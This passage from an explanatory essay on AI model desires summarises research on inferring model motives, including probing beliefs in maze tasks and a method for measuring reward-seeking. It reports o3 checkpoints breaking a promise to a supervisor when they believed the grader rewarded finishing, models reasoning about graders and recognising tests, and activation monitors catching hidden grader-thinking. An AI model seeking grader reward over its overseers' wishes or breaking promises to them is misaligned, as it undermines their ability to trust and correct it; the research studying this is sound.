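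Choosing also takes little effort. Someone who says she would rather save pandas than cockroaches might be expected to work harder if pandas were at stake. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do. They asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of different animals or introducing different policies. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking based on some of them predicted 94% of the rest. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would supposedly fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. AI judges compared the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

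| Entry | Compared with | How often it won |
|---|---|---|
| Written for a preferred outcome | Written for a dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Told to make the greatest possible effort | Not told this | 76.8% |
| Told "You are a world-class" writer | Told "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Written for a harmful outcome | Written with no outcome at stake | 40.5% |

The models could clearly write better when something prompted them to, but the prospect of an outcome they preferred did not improve their writing. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a less technical account of the study, adds that they wrote no better even to save 1,000 human lives than when nothing was at stake. It concludes that people should assume these models have no desires until there is evidence that they do.

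A reader of that account objected that the models could probably tell that the competition was fake. The reply was that harmful outcomes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did affect the writing, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. That reply is reasonable but incomplete, because developers train models to hold back when a request mentions something like bioweapons, and models might do this whether or not they believe the story.

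On Michael Smith's theory, an agent that wants pandas to survive is disposed to do whatever it thinks will help them. Writing a better essay would help, so the study is evidence that the models don't want the outcomes they rank highly. It is weaker evidence against the preferences that Wang and colleagues found, which are about what the model itself does next. A model could be indifferent to whether pandas survive and still reliably avoid alphabetising lists.

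### Finding out what the model believes first

An agent that fails to reach a goal may not be pursuing it, or may be wrong about where the goal is. The same difficulty arises with the accountant who stays in her job because she wrongly thinks she would lose her pension by leaving. Mathematical limits on predicting agents also come partly from not knowing what they believe. Researchers can try to read an AI model's beliefs directly.

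Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through mazes drawn in text, one step at a time. They trained a probe to infer from the model's activations what the model took each square to be. The resulting map got about 70% of the squares right and tended to mark several squares near the true goal as the goal. They then calculated the best step according to this map and compared it with the step the model took.

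On average, 82.5% of the model's steps were the best ones according to its own map. Of the steps that were mistakes in the real maze, 57.9% were correct on the map. An observer who knew only the real maze might have taken these mistakes as signs that the model wasn't trying to reach the goal. The map suggests that it was trying but was wrong about where things were.

The decoded map may not show what the model believed or what guided its steps. The real maze fitted the steps slightly better than the decoded map did, at about 87%, which would be strange if the map accurately recorded the model's beliefs. A map with random errors would also make some wrong steps look right by chance. And when the researchers changed the activations at a single layer, the model's steps didn't change, so they haven't shown that the decoded map guides them.

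The clearest sign of an unwanted aim in Arghal and colleagues' study came from the model's behaviour. The researchers placed a key that opened nothing in some mazes. The model detoured to collect it on 17% of its walks, and 75% of its wrong steps were towards it. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from text about games that picking up keys leads to progress, and that this sometimes competed with its instructions.

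### Changing what the model believes

Investigators can also learn about a model's motives by changing one thing about its situation and comparing the results. But a capable model may recognise the comparison as a test and adjust its behaviour. For example, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do what their users and developers want or what they think will be rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores their work in training. In a prompt where the two conflicted, one model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. An observer who saw only its choice would have wrongly concluded that it put the users' wishes ahead of the grader's rewards.

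Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed without telling it anything in the prompt. They made two copies of the model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a certain style of code and the company's leadership wanted the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents described only what people and graders wanted, never what AI models did, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

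Let $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ be how often the model uses style $f$ when it believes that the grader wants $f$ and the developers don't, and $R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$ how often it does so when it believes the reverse. The measure is the difference,

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. The test needs a second authority because, when the researchers tried documents about only one, models tended to assume that the others would agree with it. A model that wanted to please its developers might therefore still adopt the grader's style.

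To check the method, the researchers built three models with known objectives, which were to please the grader, the users or the leadership. The method correctly identified the objectives of the models built to please the grader and the leadership in all four sets of tasks. It identified the objective of the model built to please users in only one set, and in the others it pointed slightly towards the grader. The researchers think this model had learned its objective badly, and they have some independent evidence for that, but the result still means the method can miss an objective when the training is weak.

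They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish the job only by breaking its promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the job and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time if it believed the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In tests with coding styles, conflicts between the users and the leadership had much the same effect on early and late versions, so the model hadn't simply become more sensitive to everyone's wishes.

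This test is behavioural because the researchers judged the model by what it did. But they had to retrain the model to run the test, which nobody with only a chat window could do. The model's policy before retraining doesn't obviously contain the answer either, because when researchers presented the conflict in a message, the model could detect that it was contrived.

Internal evidence can help find the same motive when a model's output doesn't mention it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs of the model thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In a later model, Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training scores.

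None of this establishes why a model seeks the grader's approval. It might want approval for its own sake, or seek it to stop its developers from changing some other goal it has. The two motives lead to the same choices as long as the grader has power over the model. They could lead to different choices if the model believed that graders could no longer affect anything it cared about, because a model that wanted approval only as protection would then have no reason to keep seeking it. Researchers could try to teach a model that belief with another set of documents.
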